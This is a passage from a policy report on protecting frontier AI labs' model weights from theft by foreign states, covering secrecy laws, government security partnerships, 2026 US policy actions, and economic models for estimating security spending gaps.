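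| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons and materials | Life |

The gap can also be large in practice. Jonathan Toebbe, an American navy engineer, tried to sell data on submarine reactors to a foreign country but was dealing with the FBI instead. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, got a year less a day. The cases differ in many ways, and the judge in Ding's case thought his theft feeble, but the law allowed a much longer sentence in Toebbe's case.

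The state can make careless disclosure a crime. An engineer who explains a new training method to a friend at a party has probably broken her contract, but she hasn't committed trade-secret theft unless she meant someone to profit from it. The Espionage Act, by contrast, makes it a crime to lose defence information through gross negligence. Aschenbrenner claimed in 2024 that the labs' secrets were circulating at San Francisco parties, and a similar law covering those secrets might make people more careful.

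A lab can't get its weights classified by asking. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A lab could do classified work under contract, but the weights it trains for its own business would stay outside the classification system.

The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for going further. It treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Arnold wants Congress or the White House to create similar rules for AI, with state-enforced secrecy for model weights and new methods, and a classification system for the riskiest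 models.

Ordinary means sometimes protect secrets surprisingly well. Aschenbrenner points out that trading firms such as Jane Street protect methods that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation. But Jane Street sued a rival in 2024, alleging that two former traders had taken a valuable strategy with them. Trading firms also worry mostly about competitors, who can't offer an employee protection in another country.

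Criminal secrecy laws might also make security worse by hiding its failures. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report based on more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris (2025) describe executives at some top labs who dismissed their own researchers' security concerns. A former researcher told them that labs were trying to crack down on staff suspected of talking to the government. Trade-secret law already protects people who confidentially tell officials about a suspected crime, but weak security usually isn't a crime, so a secrecy law for labs would need a broader exception to cover reports of weak security.

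Harsher penalties would do most to protect research methods, which hundreds of employees carry in their heads. They would discourage careless staff and those who might sell a secret for money. They would do much less against a trained agent, who has already accepted the risk of prison and may plan to leave the country before being caught. Aldrich Ames kept spying for almost nine years despite risking life in prison, the sentence he eventually received. For weights, which a lab can lock up, controls on who can copy them matter more than a secrecy law.

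### Punishing the attacker

A lab that catches a state stealing from it can publicly accuse that state, close that state's accounts and improve its own defences. It could try to sue, but American law gives foreign governments broad immunity. The US government can indict the people responsible, freeze their assets, expel diplomats or retaliate against the attacker's networks.

The US government has taken few such steps over AI. It has mainly prosecuted Ding, sanctioned his business network and publicly accused six Chinese firms of distillation. Arnold argues that indictments like Ding's are "fundamentally reactive", since they come after the theft. They do, but punishment may still discourage the next thief. Under its new strategy, the FBI collects evidence partly to support sanctions and diplomatic action.

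Sanctions and diplomatic pressure have had mixed results against other kinds of hacking. In September 2015, while the United States was reportedly preparing sanctions, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. FireEye then reported far fewer Chinese break-ins, though it found that the decline had begun in 2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, partly over the SolarWinds hack. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the Russian group behind that hack had been reading its senior executives' emails.

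Deterring the theft of model weights would be hard. Suppose a state values a stolen model at $10 billion and sees a one-in-five chance that the United States will identify and punish it. The punishment would have to cost the state more than $50 billion to deter the theft. Sanctions on a few companies and the expulsion of a dozen diplomats would cost it far less. A state that believed the model could automate AI research would value it even more.

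Harris and Harris argue that the government should do more than punish, and that a national AI project should include offensive operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. These operations might slow a rival more than an indictment would, but they would also give it a reason to attack American labs. Companies have no say in whether the government launches them, though their data centres could become targets.

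### How many thefts would these powers stop?

A sceptic could say that force and retaliation would stop few plans to steal weights, because spies prefer to steal quietly. One way to check is to go through RAND's list of 38 routes to the weights. RAND didn't sort the routes by legal power, so matching them to powers below is a judgement.

| Power | Routes on RAND's list that it bears on | Number of routes |
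|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Armed break-in; military takeover | 2 |
| Stopping drones | Planting small devices; side-channel attacks; eavesdropping | 3 |
| Criminal secrecy law | Bribes; suppliers with access to information | 2 |
| Entering the attacker's computers | The four groups of ordinary hacking | 15 |
| Retaliation | All of them, by making the attacker less willing | 38 |

The sceptic is mostly right about force, which bears directly on only two attack routes, or five if drones count. Another reserved power, breaking into the attacker's computers, is relevant to the 15 hacking routes but usually comes too late to prevent a theft.

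However, the list can't show how much retaliation matters, because RAND's scores already include some deterrence. Its experts scored how likely an attack was to succeed, and the scores take account of whether the attacker would accept the costs and risks. An armed break-in at an American data centre seems unlikely partly because the United States would respond, and the scores would presumably rise if that deterrence disappeared. RAND also mostly assumed that foreign states would try to steal weights secretly.

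If a lab closed off most covert ways of stealing its weights, a state that badly wanted them would have more reason to consider violence. Force might therefore matter more at SL5 than at labs' current security level, where a state probably has easier options.

The list also leaves out sabotage, because RAND studied only theft. An attacker can destroy a data centre without getting past its network controls, and the law lets a lab do very little about an attack from the air. National security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed saw a real possibility that China would steal what it needed from a leading American lab and then sabotage the lab's work in a way it could deny. The government would find it difficult to retaliate, because it would first have to prove who was responsible. If altered chips ruined a training run, the lab might spend weeks looking for an engineering mistake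 before it suspected an attack.

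## How governments lend these protections to firms, and at what price

Governments already lend their powers to private companies that handle dangerous materials or do secret work. The FBI checks the fingerprints of American nuclear plant workers, for instance, and the NSA shares intelligence with military suppliers. A frontier lab could get comparable help through a classified contract, a new law, official status as critical infrastructure, a voluntary partnership or a data centre that the government owns. These routes differ in what they provide and how long they take, and each requires the lab to give up something besides money.

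### Five routes to government help

| Route | What it can unlock | How fast | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | Clearances, accredited rooms, NSA services for military suppliers, a legal basis for citizens-only jobs | Under an hour to sign up for NSA services; about eight months for a first Top Secret clearance | Labs that sell to the military or intelligence agencies |
| Statute of the nuclear kind | Checks of government files on everyone with access to the weights, wider powers for guards, criminal secrecy rules | Years | Every lab that meets the law's definition |
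| Critical-infrastructure status | Warnings, some clearances, a federal agency responsible for the sector | A day to announce, a year or more to deliver | The whole AI sector |
| Voluntary partnership | Whatever agencies can already offer, such as threat intelligence, vetting help and test attacks | Months | Willing labs that agencies want to work with |
| Government-owned facility | Official accreditation, federal guards and counterintelligence on site | Several years for a new site | A few labs whose models the government wants to protect |

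The leading labs have already taken the contract route, but its protections cover the places where the government's information is held. A lab could therefore do its Pentagon work in an accredited room while its best unreleased model sat in an ordinary data centre. A contract still helps the rest of the company a little, because a cleared security chief can hear classified warnings.

A statute could cover the weights themselves, and the chemical industry provides a precedent for checking workers against secret government files. Under the federal CFATS programme, plants with dangerous chemicals could submit workers' names to the Department of Homeland Security, which compared them with the government's terrorist watchlist. The department didn't promise to tell the plant about a match, since that might spoil an investigation. A version for labs would check names against counterintelligence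 files instead. But Congress let the law behind CFATS expire in July 2023, and the checks stopped.

Laws can also take a long time to implement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its final rules on heavier weapons for plant guards in 2023, 18 years after Congress allowed them, though it had approved some plants individually before then.

The government can confer critical-infrastructure status quickly. In January 2017, after Russia interfered in the presidential election, the homeland security secretary gave election systems that status with an announcement. The practical help came more slowly. In March 2018 a later secretary told senators that only about 20 of up to 150 state election officials had full security clearances. A centre for sharing warnings between election offices opened that year, and the federal government stopped funding it in 2025.

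Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the same status for the AI sector. It argues that no single company can defend against weaknesses shared by many companies' systems. Judging by the election example, labs would probably get meetings and general warnings fairly soon, and vetting later. The status wouldn't give a lab's guards any new powers.

A voluntary partnership can start as soon as both sides agree. Agencies can offer any help the law already allows, but they can't change employment law or let a lab shoot down drones, and they can end that help whenever they like.

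Moving an AI lab's work to a government-owned facility would help most, because state protections already apply there. The government owns the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos, though universities and companies run most of them. According to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration has formally pushed these laboratories to work with frontier AI companies, and close collaboration makes intellectual property harder to steal. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. That protects the copy there, but a thief could still go after the copies that serve OpenAI's customers.

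### What RAND learned from other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), shows why a lab might need both government help and government rules. It examines seven American schemes that make companies follow security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The researchers also interviewed people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

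The overseers who set up these schemes believed that the market alone wouldn't lead companies to protect themselves well enough. Mitch and colleagues found that the schemes depend on a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, checks that companies meet them, and penalties for those that don't. Where any of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps appeared. Consulting companies and matching the demands to each one's risk and resources also helped.

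The researchers then sketched four options for AI and rated each one.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood that labs comply | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces under a new law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation that labs need before they can sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certificates from an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
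| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried any of the options on frontier labs. They also mostly reflect how well each option would make labs take steps they could already take. The option with the lowest security rating is built around state inputs, including shared intelligence, government attempts to break into a lab's systems, and access to government vetting. Enforced standards would make labs buy more protection, and government testers would check the result, but labs wouldn't learn which suppliers to distrust from a law that did nothing else.

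Congress could combine security requirements for labs with government help. In Mehta's coverage of the labs' security ratings, two former officials each emphasised one of these. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do much more and should "frankly be required to". Brianna Rosen said labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialised expertise. Both are right if labs are underspending and also lack things that only a state can supply.

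*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, calls for official hazard levels for AI models, similar to those for nuclear sites, and for independent examiners based inside the companies. It cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing inspectors in weapons factories. The examiners would know a great deal about a lab's defences, so they would need as much vetting as the staff who handle the model weights.

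### Nevo's sprint

The most detailed plan for lending state resources to labs is Nevo's proposal for a two- to three-year "sprint" led by the White House. The sprint would prepare SL5 protection in case it becomes necessary, without forcing labs to adopt it at once. This makes the plan easier for labs to accept, since any burden on their research would come later, if at all.

Nevo would build secure data centres in stages:

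1. Officials study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, including whether they could convert existing sites and what legal powers they would need.
2. The Pentagon or the Energy Department runs small pilot sites that can serve finished models but can't train large new ones. They would also act as emergency shelters for a model that turns out to be dangerous or strategically important after training.
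3. The government builds full-scale sites with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and companies would help run them, as at the national laboratories. The Pentagon would handle physical security, and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence.

The pilots would not protect a model's weights during training, so a thief might copy them from the training cluster before the lab moved the finished model to the shelter. The shelter would help most if the lab's ordinary security had held until then.

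Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would also attack important AI systems as a foreign state would. They would use undisclosed software flaws, break into buildings, deceive staff and sometimes start with an employee's login. Labs would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. But the agencies might hesitate to use their best flaws, since a lab that watched the attack could identify the flaw and report it to the software's maker. The reports on these attacks would also need careful protection, because a spy could use them to break into the labs.

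Nevo suggests that CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency design checks for staff with access to sensitive systems. These checks might require exceptions to employment law. He also wants faster clearances for key people so that they can receive classified warnings, and perhaps special protection for anyone who could defeat a lab's security alone.

The plan would add a lot of work for agencies that have other duties. CISA is short of staff, and clearances are already slow. The test attacks could probably start first, because the agencies already have the people and tools for them, whereas the data centres don't yet have a proven design.

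### American policy in December 2026

President Trump signed two documents in June 2026 that shape what labs give the government and what they may get from it.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, is mainly about access to the labs' models. The NSA's secret hacking tests, which were due by 1 August, also decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer that volunteers gives the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, according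 to a clause quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The help for labs comes under White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days later. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. These may include:

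- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems;
- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies can't do alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to military suppliers.

The memorandum covers much of Nevo's list and most of what the labs have lacked. As written, it would let a lab get NSA support without a military contract. But the agencies can choose which kinds of help to offer, the money depends on Congress, and companies get no right to sue if the help never comes. The memorandum also falls short of Nevo's plan for buildings, because the high-security computing sites that agencies must plan would serve the government's own work.

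The 120 days ran out on 3 October. Some cooperation may be secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials and companies were working on undisclosed safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. The most visible result so far is the agencies' September warning about Chinese distillation, which *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covered. A public warning helps labs only a little, because the attackers can read it too.

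Outside experts still thought labs needed more help at the end of the year. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) urged Washington to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. A few days later, Rosen called for classified assessments. In its August risk report, Anthropic admitted that its security wasn't good enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, according to Mehta, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

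Congress has taken a smaller step. According to ClearanceJobs, a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act has the government write an "AI Security Playbook" covering weight protection, insider threats, clearance decisions, network access and counterintelligence. The Director of National Intelligence would consult AI developers while preparing it. It could be very useful if it explained how agencies protect their own secrets, which labs now have to infer from published rules, but the playbook wouldn't give labs the clearances or counterintelligence it recommends.

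Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it is voluntary and covers the companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might find weaknesses that a lab could fix with its own money, but the reported terms don't commit the government to supplying anything.

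Labs have asked for several of these protections. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic requested classified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, and faster clearances for industry staff. OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, published in January 2025, called on the government to brief developers about threats to the industry. OpenAI's longer proposal of June 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, covered regulation more broadly and would build a federal framework partly out of existing and pending state laws, as Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology explains.

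The labs also want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Only Congress can grant one. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes that labs using the exemption should regularly publish the weights of capable models that have passed independent risk tests. A lab would then give away some of its weights in exchange for better protection for the rest. That could be a reasonable trade if the published models were well behind the best ones and the lab were sure that they didn't reveal its newest methods.

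### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, a week after Trump offered the labs help, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, or letting any foreign person use them, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. The analysis calls the extension of export controls to AI models, and to access to them, unprecedented.

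The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. Such letters can take effect immediately, without public consultation. HEAL Security reported that Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about controlling emerging technologies and on a regulation meant to keep exports away from foreign military-intelligence services.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to the German broadcaster DW, officials had found potential vulnerabilities that could allow people to misuse the models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone, though its other models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses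 and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy in their contracts.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. In late June, officials allowed a small group of American cybersecurity firms to use Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence, ending an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick attributed the change to a review of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong users, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing a letter Reuters had seen, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

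The order did little to stop a state from stealing the weights, because it controlled who could use the models without changing the servers. It might have kept out some hostile users, but spies could still try to steal a model without applying for a licence.

Still, the government had a serious reason to act quickly if it believed people could misuse the models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. They say this kind of ability reportedly prompted the order. An export letter can take effect within hours, while a new law would take months at least.

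The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy around it and the lack of any explicit law. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order made the government's voluntary scheme "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI's next launch supports this to some extent. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of more widely as it had planned. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the full launch. OpenAI might have agreed without the order, since it was already working with officials, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor.

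### Costs in staff, ownership and secrecy

A lab could lose a lot if government help came with a limit on foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It also notes press reports that officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

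Export rules are looser than clearance rules for green-card holders, because they don't treat them as foreign persons. A green-card holder could keep working under an order like June's, even though she couldn't get a clearance. Someone on a temporary work visa would be locked out. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers were on such visas, the lab would lose them all overnight, and the remaining staff would have to take over experiments they hadn't designed.

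Just Security recommends that labs prepare by adopting technology control plans, which defence and chip companies have used for decades to set out who may see controlled information and under what conditions. Most lab employees would need only a basic check. Those who work with unreleased models would answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could copy the weights would undergo much deeper vetting. The lab would also record what staff ask its internal models, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file.

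A plan like this might have let Anthropic keep some staff at work in June, but it would still have needed licences for foreign staff. Each licence application covers one person and takes time. Exceptions exist for some partner countries, but none covers Chinese nationals, who include many of the best researchers. If a model's answers counted as military technical data, the government's policy would be to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

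Government vetting could get around a problem in California law. When an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant, the applicant can request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this could prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. The government could keep the evidence and give the lab only a recommendation. But the lab would then have to act on advice it couldn't check, and officials can be wrong, as the cases against Anming Hu and Gang Chen showed.

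A company that wants a facility clearance also has to report foreign shareholders with stakes of 5% or more. AI labs need huge amounts of money and have raised some of it from foreign state funds. Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI. A lab that expects to need a clearance therefore has a reason to refuse a foreign investor who wants a board seat.

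Secrecy makes the other drawbacks harder to judge. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a White House official said the government had finished its framework for reviewing new models by the August deadline, but officials hadn't published it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also warned, in more neutral terms, that the government might widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

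Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass or fail it. But at a lab whose engineers mostly lack clearances, an engineer might have to change a model to satisfy a test whose contents she isn't allowed to know.

### Help that the government can withdraw

Government help that a firm gets through a contract can end when the contract does. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its agreement with the Pentagon for classified work to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. The Pentagon then moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, and the administration has defended the label in court. The day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems, according to the Center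 for American Progress.

The dispute was about weapons, but it could also affect a lab's security against spies. If such a disagreement with the Pentagon made a lab ineligible for the NSA's services for military suppliers, the lab could lose the agency's warnings, even though foreign intelligence services would be just as interested in its weights.

Trump's June memorandum formalised this risk by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies (Crowell & Moring, 2026). One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. An exception could let a lab's warnings continue during a dispute, but the agency in that dispute would decide whether to grant it.

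A lab should keep its own defences working even when the government offers better ones. If it replaced its private vetting with government checks and then lost them, it would have no current record of its employees' debts or foreign contacts. Running both systems costs more, but the private one would remain after a change of policy or president.

A statute would reduce the risk of losing help, because officials would need grounds for cutting off a particular company and the company could challenge them in court. Government ownership of the data centre would make the risk much larger, since an agency that owned the building could in principle lock the lab out of its own model as well as withdraw its guards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that the Pentagon dispute publicly raised the question of when a state might decide a lab is too important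 to leave in private hands. Moving a lab's best model to a federal site would make such a takeover much easier, whether or not anyone intended it.

### A comparison with the United Kingdom

Britain offers some of this help on easier terms. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a free service called Early Warning that alerts organisations to signs of attack on their networks, using some information that isn't available elsewhere. Any British organisation can join, even without a defence contract. An arm of MI5, the domestic security service, advises companies on countering spies, securing buildings and vetting staff.

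A British company can't buy clearances either, because it needs a government sponsor. But British vetting depends more on how long someone has lived in the country than on citizenship. It usually requires five years of residence for the middle level and ten for the highest, so a foreign researcher who has settled in London can often qualify, though some government jobs are only for British citizens. This would suit a lab with an international staff much better than the American rule.

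Britain also imposes its ownership rules on companies that haven't asked for help. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone taking more than 25% of a company that does certain kinds of AI work must notify the government, which can block the deal.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, which limits what Britain can do for it. British agencies can warn it, advise it and investigate a spy on its staff, but they can't guarantee that its researchers will be allowed to use their own models. If the US Commerce Department sent Google a letter like the one Anthropic received, British researchers in London would need American licences to keep working. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, suggest that countries in this position negotiate guarantees of access in advance, because the state where a model is made can cut off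 its allies within days.

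## What this means for measuring the gap in dollars

A lab's dollar gap is the extra yearly spending it needs to reach a stated level of protection. A government can grant, withhold or withdraw much of the help the lab needs, so the size of the gap depends on what the government does. Any estimate of the gap therefore depends on an assumption about government help, even if that assumption is unstated. Changing it can turn an estimated gap of a few million dollars into one that no amount of spending would close.

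### Copying budgets and pricing lists

The quickest way to estimate the gap is to compare the lab with similar companies. If they spend 10% of their technology budgets on security and the lab spends 4%, the gap is 6% of the lab's technology budget.

This method shows whether a lab spends unusually little on security compared with other companies. It can't show whether the lab would stop an OC5 attacker, because other companies mostly pay for protection against criminals. A large budget also doesn't rule out simple mistakes. In August 2021 Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion on cybersecurity over five years, some of it on products for customers. The Russian hackers who later read its executives' emails got in by guessing the password of an old test account.

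Comparing a lab's security budget with an intelligence agency's understates the gap, because the agency's security office relies on background investigations, spy-catching and warnings that other parts of the government supply and pay for. A lab that matched the office's budget would still lack that support.

A more careful analyst starts from a list of measures, such as RAND's SL5 benchmark or the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. He prices every item, adds up the prices and subtracts what the lab already spends. With invented prices, three of the items might look like this:

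- A security team of 100 people, at $600,000 each, costs $60 million a year.
- Twenty guard posts staffed around the clock need about 100 guards. At $120,000 each, they cost $12 million a year.
- Strict access rules slow down 1,000 researchers, who cost $1 million each, by 10%. The lab loses $100 million of work a year.

The lost work costs more than the guards and the security team combined, but it wouldn't appear in a security budget, so an analyst who counts only spending may miss the cost that managers care about most.

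The analyst also has to decide how to handle the rows for state inputs. For security clearances, he could enter the price of a private substitute such as SenL, enter zero or leave the row empty, and the total would look equally complete in each case.

### What SL5 might cost a whole lab

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on Anthropic's security team, guessed in a February 2024 talk that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget (Ladish 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). He said the estimate wasn't well calibrated.

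A third of a frontier lab's budget is now billions of dollars a year. According to OODA Loop's *Frontier AI Lab Dynamics*, Anthropic spends $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, on computing from SpaceX's data centres. A third of that is $5 billion. If Anthropic kept all that computing and added security until it made up a third of the total, the security would cost $7.5 billion a year. Both figures leave out salaries and all other suppliers. OODA Loop also reports a projection that OpenAI will burn $14 billion in 2026. Its total spending must be higher, since burn is what a company spends beyond its income.

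These sums probably reflect the price of computing more than the price of security. When a lab doubles its chips, the cost of shielded racks roughly doubles, but the cost of background checks and a security team doesn't. A guess stated as a share of the budget therefore grows whenever the lab signs a bigger computing contract. Ladish's figure is better evidence that a well-informed person expected SL5 to be extremely expensive than that it would cost any particular sum.

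Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars for secure data centres is a construction cost, so an analyst would have to spread it over the life of the buildings. If the bill came to $30 billion and the buildings lasted 15 years, the cost would be $2 billion a year before interest.

Even Ladish doesn't think the money would be enough, because he considers SL5 very unlikely without heavy government involvement. His figure of a third of the budget is therefore what SL5 would cost if the government also helped.

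### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have a more principled way to work out security budgets. In 2002 two researchers at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled a firm that is deciding how much more to spend on protecting one set of information. Their model has five terms:

- λ is the loss in dollars if a thief succeeds.
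- t is the chance that someone attacks.
- v is the information's vulnerability, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more.
- z is the extra spending on security.
- S(z, v) is the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z.

They write L for t × λ. The firm's expected loss is v × L if it spends nothing more and S(z, v) × L if it spends z, so the net benefit of spending z is:

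[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a foreign service is certain to attack a lab this year, and a theft would cost the lab $1 billion. The attack succeeds with probability 0.9·e^(−z/100), where z is the lab's security spending in millions of dollars. The chance starts at 90%, and every extra $69 million or so halves it. The lab does best by spending 100 × ln 9, or about $220 million, which leaves a 10% chance of theft. Beyond that, another million would reduce the expected loss by less than a million.

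Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 37% of the expected loss. In this example it is 24%. Security managers have often quoted 37% as a rule, but Willemson constructed a case in which a firm should spend up to 50%, and showed that slightly looser assumptions allow figures close to 100%. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the model, includes the caveat that the rule doesn't always hold.

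The model gives the spending that is best for the firm, while the dollar gap depends on the spending needed to reach a stated level of protection. An analyst can use the same function S to calculate both. To find the gap, the analyst chooses the highest acceptable chance of theft, solves for the required spending z, and subtracts what the lab spends now.

This works for any target above zero because Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can bring the chance of a breach "arbitrarily close to zero" by spending enough. The assumption fails if only a government can close some route to the weights, because the risk on that route then can't fall below some nonzero level, however much the lab spends.

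Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model doesn't cover national assets or catastrophic losses. They also assumed a single threat and doubted that a more complicated model would add insight. That was reasonable for the firms they had in mind. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites IBM's 2024 estimate that the average data breach costs nearly $5 million. Under the 37% rule, a firm certain to suffer such a breach should spend less than $2 million to prevent it.

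A price can also be finite but enormous. One of the two families of functions is S = v^(αz+1), where α measures how much each dollar achieves. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) points out that with such functions, protection becomes extremely expensive as vulnerability approaches one. If α is 0.1 and z is in millions of dollars, cutting the risk to 10% costs about $209 million if it starts at 90%, and about $2.3 billion if it starts at 99%. A company with ordinary defences probably starts close to certain theft against an OC5 attacker, so a small error in estimating its starting risk could change its dollar gap by billions.

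Yearly figures are also a weak measure because security builds up and wears out. Callegaro and colleagues treat it as a stock that grows with spending and loses a fixed share of its value each year. If the loss is 20% a year, a lab that starts from nothing and spends $200 million a year has $181 million of working protection after one year and $632 million after five. Two labs with the same yearly budget can therefore have very different levels of protection, and a lab that starts late needs extra money to catch up.

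### An example with two routes to theft

Now suppose the foreign service can also steal the weights through an insider. Each year it mounts one top-priority operation against the lab, using both routes. The numbers are invented:

- Hacking succeeds with probability p1 = 0.9·e^(−z/100), as before.
- The insider route succeeds with probability p2 = 0.30 if the lab relies on private vetting and monitoring, or 0.05 if the government also checks staff against its files.

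The two routes are independent, so the lab is safe only if both fail. The total chance of theft is:

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Gordon and Loeb used the same formula in a footnote on two threats but left it out of their model. RAND also gives some support for the independence assumption, having found that separate kinds of attack can often act as independent paths to the weights.

Suppose the lab wants no more than a 20% chance of theft. With state vetting, the insider route fails 95% of the time, so hacking must fail at least 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 84.2% of the time and can succeed at most 15.8% of the time. Solving 0.9·e^(−z/100) = 0.158 gives z = $174 million a year.

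Without state vetting, the insider route alone succeeds 30% of the time, so the lab would miss its target however much it spent on hacking defences. This holds whether or not the two routes are independent, because the total chance of theft can't be lower than the chance on either route.

The table gives the results for several targets, and the gap for a lab that now spends $50 million a year.

| Highest acceptable chance of theft | Spending needed without state vetting | Spending needed with state vetting | Gap without state vetting | Gap with state vetting |
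|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $115 million | $64 million | $65 million | $14 million |
| 40% | $184 million | $89 million | $134 million | $39 million |
| 35% | $253 million | $105 million | $203 million | $55 million |
| 20% | No sum is enough | $174 million | Infinite | $124 million |

State vetting is worth more to the lab as its target gets stricter. At a 50% target it saves $51 million a year, and at 35% it saves about $149 million. As the target approaches 30%, the saving grows without limit.

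The 30% figure is the weakest part of the example. It is the insider risk that remains after the lab has done everything it can by itself, and there is no good public evidence for its size. Two-person rules and caps on outgoing data might make it much smaller. If the lab could cut the insider risk to 10% by itself, it could reach the 20% target for $209 million. State vetting would then save the lab $35 million a year, but the lab could reach the target without vetting. The claim that no sum is enough is true only if the lowest risk a lab can reach by itself is higher than the risk it is willing to accept.

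### Why one lab can have four different gaps

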